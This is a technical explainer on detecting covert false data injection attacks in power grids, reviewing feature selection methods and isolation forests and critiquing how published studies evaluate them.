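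Researchers have long known that attackers can hide small changes to data within normal variation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in two studies of the problem. Yu, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *An Integrated Detection System Against False Data Injection Attacks*, used anomaly detection only for strong attacks, which inject large amounts of false data in a short time. For subtle manipulation they added watermarking, in which the defender marks genuine data to reveal tampering. Ge, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Detecting Data Integrity Attacks in Smart Grid*, noted that an adversary could adjust the volume of injected data to avoid detection. They tested a statistical detector, a machine-learning detector and a detector that accumulates evidence over successive observations.

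The table of bell curves quantifies this trade-off. The distance d is proportional to the size of the change, so halving an attack that lies three standard deviations from normal reduces the best detection rate from 91% to 44%, at 5% false alarms. Reducing the attack to a sixth of its original size lowers the rate to 13%. Operators would also learn little from an alarm, because if 1% of snapshots carried an attack that small, only about 2.5% of the alarms would be real.

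Weaker attacks usually do less damage, though not always. Esnaola and colleagues point out that the changes least likely to trigger an alarm are not necessarily those that distort the estimate most. An attack can also affect the readings and the estimated state to very different degrees. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, simulated attacks that changed the readings by about as much as meter noise does, yet moved the estimated state by more than 5%.

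Li and colleagues compared several learned detectors on these attacks, using the 14-, 30-, 57- and 118-bus systems and load profiles from a utility in Pittsburgh. An isolation forest failed on all four grids. Two neural networks that track readings over time did well on the 14-bus grid, but on larger grids they had trouble locating the attack and raised false alarms after it had ended. An autoencoder did better on the larger grids but showed no response on the smallest. Their new detector worked on all four until meter noise exceeded about twice the experiments' usual level. Above that level, no method could separate attacks from normal variation.

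Their results come from a demanding simulated test and are not a forecast of performance on a real grid. The attacker could normally alter every sensor and had plenty of past data, and the same team designed both the attack and the detector that beat it. Their explanation of why small attacks succeed does fit the theory, though. When the grid's operating point changes, the pattern of normal readings changes too, so a small false change can pass for a legitimate one. They expect this to get worse as AI-based forecasting and dispatch change how grids operate.

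At the extreme, the false readings have the same distribution as normal ones. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* notes that many tests proposed as improvements on the residual test catch only attacks that cause abnormal states, and that some fail when an attacker substitutes genuine past readings. These readings obey every circuit law because the grid produced them. The total variation distance between them and normal readings is zero for a detector that judges each snapshot by itself and ignores the time of day.

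### What the detector reads

The limit on detection depends on the data a detector receives. Hoque and colleagues compared their residual-based detector with two others on the simulated 14-bus grid, using the same kind of classifier but different features for each. The three feature sets were network traffic data, the residual of every meter, and both combined.

The experiment used three kinds of simulated attack: a disturbance of the message traffic that left the measurements consistent, crude changes to reported values, and covert changes of the form Hc. The classifier was trained on a mixture of all three. Each set of features had its own threshold, intended to give 5% false alarms on normal data. The experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds.

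| Features | Traffic attacks detected | Crude value changes detected | Covert attacks detected | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% | 5.9% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6.2% |

For covert attacks, every feature set gave a detection rate about equal to the false-alarm rate, as the bound predicts when attacked and normal data have the same distribution. The classifier could learn to detect the other two attacks, so its failure on covert attacks came from the features. Covert attacks leave the residuals unchanged, and the simulated traffic features contained no trace of the altered values, so combining the two kinds of features did not help.

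A more powerful model would not have helped either, a point the same team made using recordings of real traffic between control equipment, divided into 7,107 two-minute windows. Using traffic features alone, a classifier detected 98% of windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those in which an attacker replayed old messages, with false alarms on 2.4% of normal windows. For three attacks that manipulated reported values, it detected only 35%, 32% and 11% of windows. The team attributes this to the features, which described only the headers and timing of messages and not the values inside them.

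Those low rates are still above 2.4%, so even attacks on values seem to leave some trace in real traffic. In the 14-bus experiment, the researchers generated the traffic features themselves and gave covert attacks no effect on them, so the 6% in the first row follows from the design. An intruder on a real network might disturb it in ways a monitor could detect. The low rate for residuals applies more generally because it follows from the algebra of the linear model.

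None of the three sets included the readings or the state estimated from them. Hoque and colleagues' own work contradicts the broadest reading of their conclusion that covert attacks are invisible to every snapshot view. Their random forest separated many covert attacks from normal data using raw readings, and their comparison of estimated states with the normal pattern could reveal even a small error in a single snapshot. The experiment shows that traffic features and residuals are the wrong inputs for this attack. Other inputs, including ones that use time or network structure, can contain more information.

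By the same reasoning, simplifying the readings before they reach a detector can reduce the total variation distance between normal and attacked data but never increase it, because any set of simplified snapshots corresponds to a set of full ones. In the example of the two suburbs, opposite changes of 10 MW separated attacked from normal data by 10 standard deviations. If the detector keeps only one suburb's reading, the separation falls to 1 and the best detection rate drops from almost 100% to 26%, at 5% false alarms. Discarding readings can still help in practice, because a detector that isn't built to target particular readings loses much of its power when it has many inputs, but it helps only if the discarded readings carried little of the evidence.

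## How feature selection is used against covert attacks

Feature selection means choosing which of the grid's readings a detector uses. It cannot add evidence of an attack, but it can make a simple detector more accurate, because normal fluctuations in the readings that an attack leaves unchanged make the attack harder to notice.

### Why more readings can mean worse detection

Suppose the earlier detector, which adds up the squared deviations of independent readings, has an alarm threshold that allows 5% false alarms, and the attack's changes total three standard deviations.

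| Readings in the sum | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 23 | 33% |
| 53 | 22% |
| 233 | 11% |
| 489 | 9% |

The numbers of readings used here come from *Covert Cyber Assault Detection in Smart Grid Networks Utilizing Feature Selection*, by Saeed Ahmed and three colleagues at the University of Ulsan in South Korea. They simulated 53 readings on the 14-bus grid and 489 on the 118-bus grid, and their selection method kept 23 and 233 of them, respectively. If the 23 readings contain the attack's whole effect, selection raises the detection rate from 22% to 33%. If they contain only half of it, measured by the squared changes in the readings, the rate falls to 16%. On the larger grid, even a perfect choice of 233 readings raises the detection rate by only two percentage points.

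Extra readings also increase the amount of data a detector needs. The covariance matrix of 489 readings has 119,805 distinct entries. If there are fewer snapshots than readings, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated in the usual way. Researchers call such problems the curse of dimensionality.

Grid readings are far from independent, and some are almost copies of each other. In the linear model, which ignores losses, the power entering a line equals the power leaving it. The reading counts in the Ulsan study exactly match what you would get by metering both ends of every branch and the injection at every bus except the reference. On the 14-bus grid, that gives 40 flows and 13 injections, and 20 of the flows repeat the other 20 apart from sign and noise. Dropping the duplicates loses only the chance to average out some meter noise.

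### Ways to reduce the inputs

A set of 53 readings has about nine quadrillion possible subsets, too many to test them all. Feature selection methods differ in how they evaluate the subsets they consider.

A filter scores readings, or sets of readings, with a statistic, without training the detector. *A Robust Cyberattack Detection Approach Using Optimal Features*, for example, uses correlations to remove irrelevant inputs. Filters are fast, but the statistic may favor readings that don't suit the detector.

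A wrapper trains the detector on each candidate subset of readings and keeps the subset that gives the best results. The chosen readings therefore suit the detector, but the search can take a long time. If the detector takes 45 minutes to train, testing 1,500 subsets would take about 47 days on one machine.

Embedded selection uses a model's training to measure how much each input contributes. *Intrusion Detection in SCADA-based Power Grids* (2021) ranks inputs with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The paper reports that passing only the top-ranked inputs to a classifier improved the detection rate and speed.

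Feature extraction also reduces the number of inputs, but it replaces the readings with new quantities calculated from them. Principal component analysis (PCA) forms weighted sums of all the readings and keeps the few sums that vary most, which can discard the evidence of an attack. In the example of the two suburbs, whose loads usually rise and fall together, the sum of the loads accounts for 99% of the variance, so PCA would keep the sum and drop the difference. If an intruder then added 10 MW to one reading and subtracted 10 MW from the other, the remaining input would not change, although the full data would show the attack plainly.

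Selection can make the same mistake by keeping only one suburb, but the readings it keeps have a physical meaning. If an alarm depends on the flow along a particular line, an engineer knows where to look, whereas a principal component mixes readings from the whole grid. The Ulsan group also favors selection because utilities can realistically protect only some of their thousands of remote terminal units, and a short list of important readings could help them decide which. The other meters are still necessary because the state estimator needs their redundancy.

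### The genetic algorithm

The Ulsan group searches for a good subset of the readings with a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error method modeled on natural selection. The algorithm represents each subset as a string with one digit per reading, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "discard". With five readings, 10110 means keeping the first, third and fourth.

The search starts with 50 random strings and scores each one. It then picks pairs of parents, with better odds for strings that score well. In the crossover step, a child takes each digit from one parent or the other at random, so 10110 and 01100 might produce 11100. Mutation then flips an occasional digit, about one per string on the 14-bus grid, which lets the search try readings that neither parent includes. The new strings replace their parents if they score better. The cycle repeats until the score stops improving or the search reaches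 80 generations. Because the starting strings are random, the group runs the search 30 times and keeps only readings that appear in more than 70% of the runs.

The score, called the fitness, is

F = C̄ / S̄

The numerator C̄ is the mean distance of samples from the center of their class, calculated separately for normal and attacked samples and then averaged over the two classes. A class's center is the average of each reading across its samples. The denominator S̄ is the distance between the two centers. The algorithm minimizes F because a low value means the classes are tightly clustered relative to the distance between them.

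Suppose two candidate readings each have a spread of 0.13. An attack moves the average of reading A by 1.0 and the average of reading B by 0.1.

| Subset | Spread | Distance between centers | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| A and B | about 0.18 | about 1.0 | about 0.18 |

Reading A is ten times better by this measure because the attack shifts it by several times its normal spread. Adding reading B makes the score worse because B adds as much spread as A but almost no separation between normal and attack data.

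A single reading always achieves the lowest possible F. When readings are combined, their squared distances add up, and the combined squared spread is at least the sum of the individual squared spreads, so no subset can score better than its best single member. A complete search would therefore end with a one-input detector, which would protect a whole grid poorly. The group's searches kept between 43% and 51% of the readings on all four test grids, close to the half that a random string would contain. They probably stopped well short of the minimum, which may have made the detectors better.

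The fitness also ignores correlation. In the example of the two suburbs, an attack that moves the readings in opposite directions gives an F of about 0.8 both for either reading alone and for the pair, although only the pair reveals the attack clearly. Attacks that raise a reading as often as they lower it leave the centers close together, so F is large however big the individual changes are.

### Two detectors based on distance

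Two simple detectors use the selected readings. Each treats a snapshot of the readings as a point, measures its plain distance from a center, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

The version that the paper calls unsupervised calculates the center from all the training samples, normal and attacked, and sets the boundary at their average distance from it. This is a strange choice if attacks are rare, because between 42% and 50% of samples in bell-shaped data lie farther from the center than average. A detector trained on data without attacks would therefore flag nearly half of all normal snapshots. The boundary is far enough out to be useful only if the training data contain enough distant attacked samples.

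The supervised version uses labels to calculate the center from normal samples alone. It then takes the 10% of normal samples farthest from the center and sets the boundary at their average distance. If the data are bell-shaped, about 4% of normal snapshots fall outside the boundary, or roughly 14 false alarms a day at one snapshot every four minutes.

The group tested both on the 14-, 39-, 57- and 118-bus systems. They drew each load at random from within 10% of its base value and generated 360 samples, representing one day at four-minute intervals. Between 24 and 60 of these contained an attack. They used three quarters of the samples for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

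F1 was above 90% on all four grids, and the area under the ROC curve was close to 1. Both detectors were more accurate than an earlier method that combined PCA with a statistical test. They also did better than neighborhood component analysis, another supervised feature selection method.

The attacks must have been easy to distinguish for the unsupervised version to do so well. With 24 attacked samples out of 360, an F1 of 90% requires a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. If the 23 readings selected on the 14-bus grid varied independently, the boundary would be far enough out to keep false alarms that low only if the attacked samples lay about six times as far from the center as normal ones. Correlated readings would require a larger gap. The narrow range of loads helps explain how the attacks could have stood out so clearly. A false state that implies a 20% rise in demand would fall outside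 the range of the data, but a rise of that size could be normal on a real grid in the evening.

The test set was also small, with 90 samples. The whole data set had only 24 attacked samples, and about six of them would be in the test set, so missing one would lower the detection rate by about 17 percentage points. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The paper also reports large savings in time.

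| System | Readings | Readings kept | Genetic algorithm and unsupervised detector | PCA and statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 53 | 23 | 0.11 s | 2.0 s |
| 39-bus | 130 | 61 | 0.13 s | 4.3 s |
| 57-bus | 216 | 111 | 0.23 s | 7.5 s |
| 118-bus | 489 | 233 | 0.52 s | 10.8 s |

These times are very unlikely to include all 30 runs of the search. If every run lasted the full 80 generations, the search would require computing 120,000 scores, leaving about a millionth of a second for each on the smallest grid. Either way, a method that takes 11 seconds is fast enough, because the snapshots are four minutes apart.

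None of these comparisons shows whether the same detectors would have done worse without feature selection, using all the readings. The PCA method used a different detector as well as different inputs, so either could have caused its lower accuracy.

### The hidden need for labels

The genetic algorithm can't calculate F without labels that mark each sample as normal or attacked. The "unsupervised" detector therefore depends on labels to select its features, even though it doesn't use them afterward. Without records of covert attacks, utilities would have to simulate them, and a real attack that differed from the simulated ones might affect readings that the algorithm had discarded.

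*Covert Cyber Assault Detection in Smart Grid Networks Utilizing Feature Selection* describes selecting the readings before dividing the data into training and test sets. The labels of the test samples therefore influenced the selection, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. Even if no reading on the 118-bus grid responded to the attack, the averages of 24 attacked and 336 normal samples would differ by chance, by around 0.2 standard deviations in a typical reading and around 0.7 in the most extreme of 489 independent readings. A search that uses all the data would pick the readings with the largest chance differences, and the test samples would seem to confirm the choice because they helped to produce it.

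The same group published a fully supervised version of the idea that year and openly presented it as needing labels. In *Feature Selection–Based Detection of Covert Cyber Deception Assaults*, Ahmed, Lee and colleagues (2018) again used a genetic algorithm to select readings and tested the scheme on the same four grids. They reported significantly higher accuracy than existing machine-learning methods.

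### Better detection or just faster training?

Some experiments test feature selection more directly by running the same detector with and without it. Sakhnini, Karimipour and Dehghantanha (2019), in *Smart Grid Cyber Attacks Detection using Supervised Learning and Heuristic Feature Selection*, combined three search methods with three classifiers on the 14-, 57- and 118-bus systems. The search methods were a genetic algorithm; cuckoo search, loosely based on the way cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests; and particle swarm optimization, in which candidate solutions move toward the best ones found so far. All three were wrappers that scored each feature subset by the classifier's accuracy. The training data had 10,000 samples, half of them attacked, and the test data had 1,000.

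The genetic algorithm gave the highest accuracy in most cases and generally kept the fewest readings. The table shows the algorithm's results with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes, and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each sample the most common label among the training samples most similar to it.

| System | Readings, all → selected | Support vector machine, accuracy | Nearest neighbors, accuracy |
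|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 34 → 8 | 90.8% → 90.5% | 80.3% → 82.3% |
| 57-bus | 137 → 56 | 88.3% → 87.4% | 83.1% → 85.6% |
| 118-bus | 304 → 122 | 84.9% → 90.6% | 74.6% → 78.2% |

The nearest-neighbor classifier improved in all nine combinations of search method and grid, by up to 3.6 percentage points. This fits the theory, because the classifier measures similarity by plain distance and cannot exclude irrelevant readings. Most gains are small for a test of 1,000 samples, where chance alone can shift an 80% accuracy by a point or more, but their consistency suggests a real effect.

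The support vector machine lost a little accuracy in seven of the nine cases. Its one large gain, on the 118-bus grid, may have come from correcting a poorly matched classifier setting. Sakhnini and colleagues tuned the classifier on the 14-bus grid with all 34 readings and used the same settings everywhere. One setting determines how quickly a training sample's influence fades with distance, and distances grow with the number of readings. Cutting 304 readings to 122 brought the distances closer to those the setting was chosen for, so retuning the classifier might have achieved the same improvement without dropping any readings. The other two search methods also removed many readings from the 118-bus grid, and accuracy fell slightly with both.

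The third classifier, a small neural network, stayed near 50% on the two larger grids with or without feature selection, which is no better than guessing when half the samples are attacked.

Ashrafuzzaman's (2020) doctoral dissertation at the University of Idaho, *Stealthy False Data Injection Attack Detection in Power Transmission System*, used a much simpler embedded method, which ranks readings with a random forest. Each tree learns from a random sample of the snapshots and readings, and each branching point splits the data on one reading. A reading's rank depends on how much its splits, in total, help to separate the classes. On the AC model, with voltages and reactive power included, he kept the top 21 of 122 readings for the 14-bus grid and the top 43 of 547 for the 57-bus grid.

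Detection did not change. He reports the same performance figures with the full and reduced sets, for supervised and unsupervised detectors. Training times on the 14-bus grid, with about 100,000 snapshots, fell sharply:

| Detector | 122 readings | 21 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 2 h 28 min | 45 min |
| One-class support vector machine (polynomial) | 2 h 13 min | 4 min 44 s |
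| Local outlier factor | 51 min | 14 min |
| Decision tree | 1 min 55 s | 1.6 s |
| Elliptic envelope | 1 min 24 s | 12 s |
| Isolation forest | 19 s | 8 s |

Local outlier factor, the elliptic envelope, the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest are unsupervised detectors, but a random forest trained on labeled attacks chose their inputs. Like the Ulsan group's unsupervised scheme, they depend indirectly on those labels.

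The detector did as well with 21 readings as with 122, even though 21 are too few to determine the 27 state variables of an AC model. This is possible because normal states vary in only a few directions, as Hoque and colleagues found. A moderate number of well-placed readings can track those directions, and most of the remaining readings are then redundant.

Ashrafuzzaman's simulated attacks ranged in scope from one substation's readings to those of the whole grid. A feature ranking learned from attacks on one substation will tend to favor that substation's meters, and a detector limited to those meters could miss an attack elsewhere. The result shows that the discarded readings were redundant for the simulated attacks, but not that they are redundant for covert attacks in general.

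More recent work with real equipment also found a small benefit. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) used a public data set from a laboratory power system with two generators, two transmission lines and four measuring devices. The task was to sort the 78,377 samples into attacks, including data injection and false commands, and natural events such as short circuits.

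They wrapped a genetic algorithm around Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that splits the data at more random points. Their fitness function includes an explicit cost for each reading:

J = 0.95 × (1 − macro-F1) + 0.05 × (share of readings kept)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. With these weights, cutting 112 readings to about 27 would offset a loss of up to four points of macro-F1, but macro-F1 rose. Over five runs, the method kept 25 to 30 readings and averaged a macro-F1 of 0.921, compared with 0.912 for all 112 readings. Every run beat the full set, although by less than 1.2 points.

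This study used labels properly, scoring subsets on validation data and reporting results on a separate test set, but it divided the samples among those sets at random. If neighboring samples from the same event land in both training and test data, a classifier can do well by recognizing events from the training data. Hoque and colleagues measured this kind of effect on another laboratory dataset. Their random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the samples before dividing them, but only 0.88 when they trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones, a drop much larger than the gain from selection.

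The evidence therefore supports feature selection mainly as a way to shorten training. It slightly improves some detectors, particularly those that compare samples by distance, and seldom reduces accuracy by much. Faster training helps researchers who want to try many detectors, but it matters less in a control room because, as Ashrafuzzaman notes, an operator would normally train a detector offline before deploying it.

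### When the network layout changes

Faster training is more valuable when the network layout changes, as it often does. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 60 MW between two substations, 30 MW on each. If the first line goes out of service, the second carries all 60 MW. A detector that kept only the second line's reading then receives twice its normal value and will probably raise an alarm on every snapshot until the first line returns. A detector that kept only the first line's reading receives a zero, which gives no information about the 60 MW still flowing.

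A detector with all the readings would also rate the new pattern as unusual. But it would have more information, since its readings would show that the power entering and leaving the two substations has not changed and that the flows still balance. Feature selection removes some of these readings because they add little while the grid's layout stays the same.

The published experiments give little evidence on whether a set of readings selected for one grid layout remains good for another. The Ulsan group and Sakhnini and colleagues varied the size of the grid, but they chose a new set of readings and trained a new detector for each test system, so their results show only that the procedure works on grids of different sizes. Mohammed, Al-Jumaily and colleagues (2024) note in *A Review on the Evaluation of Feature Selection Using Machine Learning* that researchers usually assess an algorithm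 in a single grid scenario and that it may not work on grids of other sizes.

After a lasting change in the grid's layout, a utility would have to repeat the feature selection as well as the training. It would need new normal data, which the control center can collect only as the grid operates in its new layout, and new simulated attacks, because the old ones fit the old equations. Computation is a minor part of the work with a fast filter or a random-forest ranking, but with a wrapper around a slow detector it could take longer than the outage.

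## How an isolation forest looks for covert attacks

An isolation forest needs no labeled attacks, unlike the genetic algorithm, which needs them to select readings. It repeatedly cuts the data at random and counts the cuts needed to isolate each snapshot. An unusual snapshot tends to be isolated after a few cuts, while an ordinary one takes more because it has many similar neighbors.

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) and developed it in *Isolation-based anomaly detection* (2012). Most earlier detectors modeled normal data and flagged whatever fitted the model badly. Isolation forests instead rely on anomalies being "few and different", without modeling normal data. Covert attacks may be neither few nor different, which explains most of the method's weaknesses against them.

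### Cutting the data at random

The usual forest has 100 trees. Each tree starts from its own random sample of 256 snapshots and grows by repeating the same steps:

1. Choose one reading at random.
2. Choose a cut value at random between that reading's lowest and highest values in the group.
3. Send the snapshots below the cut to one side and the rest to the other, and treat each side as a new group.

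A branch stops growing when its group contains only one snapshot or only identical ones, or when it reaches a height limit. The limit is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, which is eight cuts for 256 snapshots (Jain, Seth and Tomar, 2026, *Corrected mean depths and pairwise score fluctuations in isolation trees*).

To score a snapshot, the software sends it down every tree and counts the cuts it passes, called the path length. If the snapshot reaches the height limit together with others, the software adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. Scoring is fast because, with 100 trees, a snapshot goes through at most 800 comparisons. Each tree trains on 256 snapshots, however long the utility's records are.

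The score converts the average path length to a number between 0 and 1:

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

E[h] is the average path length over all the trees, n is the sample size for each tree, and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The term c(n) is the average path length expected in a random tree of n snapshots. The survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to binary search trees, which have the same structure and whose average search length was already known. For 256 snapshots, c(n) is about 10.24.

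| Average path length | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.44 |

A score close to 1 indicates an anomaly, and a score well below 0.5 indicates an ordinary snapshot. A path length can exceed the depth limit of eight because, when a snapshot reaches the limit with others, the forest adds an estimate of the splits still needed to isolate it. For example, a snapshot that reaches the limit with ten others gets a path length of 8 + c(11), or about 12.

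For a single reading, the average path length has an exact formula, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*. They assumed trees without a height limit. Put the n training values in order, x₁ to xₙ. The average number of cuts needed to isolate xᵢ is

h(xᵢ) = Σⱼ₌₂…ᵢ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁…ₙ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

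Each gap between neighboring values contributes its length divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end. In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) compare this ratio to how large the gap looks from xᵢ, since even a wide gap looks small from far away.

Suppose the flow on one line is 30, 31, 32, 33 and 50 MW in five snapshots. The first cut falls somewhere between 30 and 50, and 17 of those 20 MW lie between 33 and 50, so there is an 85% chance that a single cut isolates the last value. With c(5) = 2.57, the results are:

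| Flow (MW) | Average cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.68 | 0.48 |
| 31 | 3.39 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 3.44 | 0.39 |
| 33 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1.16 | 0.73 |

The values 30 and 33 also score higher than the two between them, although both are normal, because values at the edge of their group take fewer cuts to isolate.

### The contamination rate

The scores only rank the snapshots, so the user must choose a threshold for the alarm. In common software, the user enters a contamination rate, which is the share of the data they assume to be anomalous, and the software sets the threshold so that this share of the training snapshots scores above it.

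With 1,000 training snapshots and a contamination rate of 10%, the detector flags 100. If 20 of the 1,000 carry an attack, at least 80 of the alarms are false. If 200 do, the detector misses at least 100. If none do, all 100 alarms are false, and new snapshots will trigger alarms at about the same rate, or about 36 times a day at one snapshot every four minutes. A utility that has never found a covert attack in its records has no good basis for choosing the rate. In a simulation, researchers know the true share and can tune the detector to it, an advantage they would not have in a control room. AUC doesn't depend on the contamination rate because it measures only how well the detector ranks attacked snapshots above normal ones.

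Davis, Godfrey and colleagues, in *Specifying Anomalous Data Spaces*, tried to avoid the assumption. They sorted the path lengths and looked for a wide gap between short and long ones. They list 15 results from repeated simulations with 5,000 values, about 1% of them anomalies. The estimated number of anomalies was exactly right in ten results, but in one it was 13 when the true number was 39. This was an easy case because the anomalies were in ranges where normal values never occurred.

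### Attacks outside and inside the normal range

All the cuts fall between the lowest and highest values in the training sample. Jain and colleagues show that a value outside this range therefore has the same path length as the nearest extreme value. Suppose the training data contain no attacks, and the forest in the five-flow example trains only on 30, 31, 32 and 33. A new reading of 50 or 500 is on the same side of every cut as 33, so all three have an average path length of 1.83.

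For 256 training values spread evenly over a range, the isolation forest's formulas give an average of 6.1 cuts to isolate a value at either end and about 10.4 to isolate one in the middle, which correspond to scores of 0.66 and 0.50. A false reading above the historical maximum would therefore score higher than ordinary readings but the same as the maximum, so any threshold that flagged one would flag the other. However, a covert attack usually has to change several readings. If several of them leave their normal ranges at once, more of the random cuts help to isolate the snapshot, so isolating it takes fewer cuts.

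False readings are harder to isolate in the middle of the data than at the edge. Zheng and colleagues calculated how far a lone value must be from its neighbors to have the shortest path. At the edge, the required distance depends only on how the normal values are spaced. In the middle, it also grows with the square root of the number of normal values, so having four times as many doubles the distance. For example, a line might carry power north by day and south by night, with a flow that is rarely near zero. A false flow near zero would be in the middle of the data, where the forest is least sensitive.

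How dense the normal data are around a false reading matters too. For a single reading inside the normal range, Jain and colleagues found that the average number of cuts approaches

2 ln m + 2γ − ½ + ln[f(x)²(x − a)(b − x)]

where m is the number of training values, f(x) is the density of normal values around x, a and b are the ends of the normal range, and γ is about 0.577. Their formula corrects the one published by Zheng and colleagues, which was too high by 2.5 cuts inside the range and by one cut at its ends. The correction doesn't affect comparisons between two values inside the range, because the constants cancel.

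According to this formula, a false reading that lands where normal values are half as dense, but no closer to the edge, has a path only about 1.4 cuts shorter. When every tree trains on the same 256 values, the difference in path length between two readings has a standard deviation of about one cut across training sets. Drawing each tree's 256 snapshots from a much longer history reduces this variation, but the 1.4-cut difference is still small compared with the four cuts that separate the middle of the range from its ends.

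Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. With a large sample, the forest detects whether a point lies in the distribution's support, meaning the region where normal data occur at all. Buschjäger, Honysz and Morik (2020), in *Randomized Outlier Detection with Trees*, argue that isolation forests and their variants approximate the probability distribution of the data. On either account, the forest can quickly isolate a consistent attack that implies a state the grid never enters, but not one that implies a typical state.

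The exact formulas apply to one reading at a time, but a grid snapshot contains dozens. Zheng and colleagues showed that averaging the one-dimensional results does not generally give the correct path length in several dimensions. With four points in two dimensions, the average path length of one point was 491/288, while averaging the results for the two separate dimensions gave 492/288. They doubt that a closed formula exists for the multidimensional case.

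### Anomalies in the relation between readings

Each cut uses one reading, which makes an attack harder to detect when the evidence is in how two readings relate. In the example of the two suburbs, whose loads average 100 MW and nearly always move together, the suspicious snapshot had loads of 110 MW and 92 MW. Each value is ordinary on its own, so a cut on either load does little to isolate the snapshot.

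Two successive cuts can isolate the attacked snapshot. If the first keeps only snapshots with more than 105 MW in the first suburb, the second suburb's load is nearly always above 100 MW in those that remain, so 92 MW becomes an extreme value. A forest with only these two inputs will often make such a pair of cuts, but with 41 inputs, only about 3% of eight-cut paths use both loads.

*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) shows the problem on maps of two-dimensional data colored by anomaly score. For one round cloud of points, the scores should rise evenly outward from the center, but the map had bands of low scores running out from the center parallel to the axes. For two clouds centered on (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10), creating "ghost" clusters of low scores where there were no data.

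A grid could produce data like this if either of two lines carries 10 MW while the other is idle. A false snapshot with 10 MW on both lines would imply twice the real load, yet it would fall on a ghost cluster. In a third test, the points followed a wave, but the forest treated them as one rectangular blob, so a point between two crests got a low anomaly score even though it was far from the curve.

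To fix this, they cut the data along lines with random slopes, or along tilted planes when there are more than two readings. In the suburbs example, the suspicious snapshot lies more than three standard deviations from the average along about one in six random directions, but along neither of the original axes. They found no appreciable difference in computing time between this extended forest and the standard one. They also tried rotating the data by a random angle before growing each tree, which improved the scores but left each tree with the same bias. Kiani (2025) later used random rotation and reported better results than with either the standard or the extended forest.

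Random slopes help less when there are many readings. Donhauzer (2026), in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, points out that a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to each axis. It is also nearly perpendicular to any other fixed direction, including the one in which a particular attack breaks the usual pattern. The one-in-six chance for two suburbs would be far lower if the detector also read dozens of unrelated meters.

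It is also unclear how much the bias reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Szalai and Horváth replaced the cuts with a network of shortest links between points, which matches the isolation forest for a single reading and has no preferred axes. On standard benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as the forest. The bias may matter more for grid readings, which are more strongly correlated than most data, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

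### Readings that carry no evidence

Because the forest picks readings at random, most of its cuts use unaffected readings when an attack changes only a few. If an attack is visible in one of 41 readings, an eight-cut path has an 18% chance of using that reading. With the 489 readings that the Ulsan group simulated on the 118-bus grid, the chance is 1.6%, so only one or two trees in a hundred would respond to the attack. If ten of the 489 readings reveal it, the chance rises to 15%.

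*Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests* (2023) measured the effect on 127 points placed at random in a ten-dimensional cube and one more placed slightly outside it along a single dimension. Across 100 repetitions, a standard forest of 100 trees had an average AUC of 0.78. A few trees scored the outlier as much more anomalous than the normal points, but averaging over all the trees diluted this. Giving the most weight to those extreme scores when combining the trees raised the AUC to 0.98.

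*Isolation-based anomaly detection*, however, reports that the method works well in high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant inputs. Both results can hold, since a few well-placed cuts can isolate a large anomaly, while one "slightly outside" the normal range is detected only if many trees respond to it. Covert attacks designed to cause small errors resemble the second, harder case.

Donhauzer notes that neither the standard nor the extended isolation forest lets operators make it more sensitive to particular readings, such as those from the lines they know matter most, and proposes a version that biases the random cuts toward chosen readings. With many readings, though, increasing the weight of one may have a negligible effect unless the increase is extreme. Removing readings before training is the simpler way to concentrate the cuts on the rest, as long as the removed readings didn't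 contain the evidence of an attack.

### Attacks that become common

A forest that trains on data containing attacks relies on those attacks being rare. Davis and colleagues expect anomalies to be infrequent and distinct "providing that they are not being introduced maliciously", a condition that covert attacks do not meet.

Anomalies can hide each other by forming a group, which statisticians call masking. A tree has to cut the group apart before any member is alone, so each member's path gets longer. Suppose a consistent attack starts and stays in place, and the forest trains on the last 30 days of snapshots. In a favorable case for detection, the first cut in every tree separates the attacked snapshots from the normal ones. The average path in each group is then about 1 + c(k), where k is the number of sampled snapshots in that group.

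| Length of attack | Attacked snapshots among 256 | Score of attacked snapshots | Score of normal snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 days | 26 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
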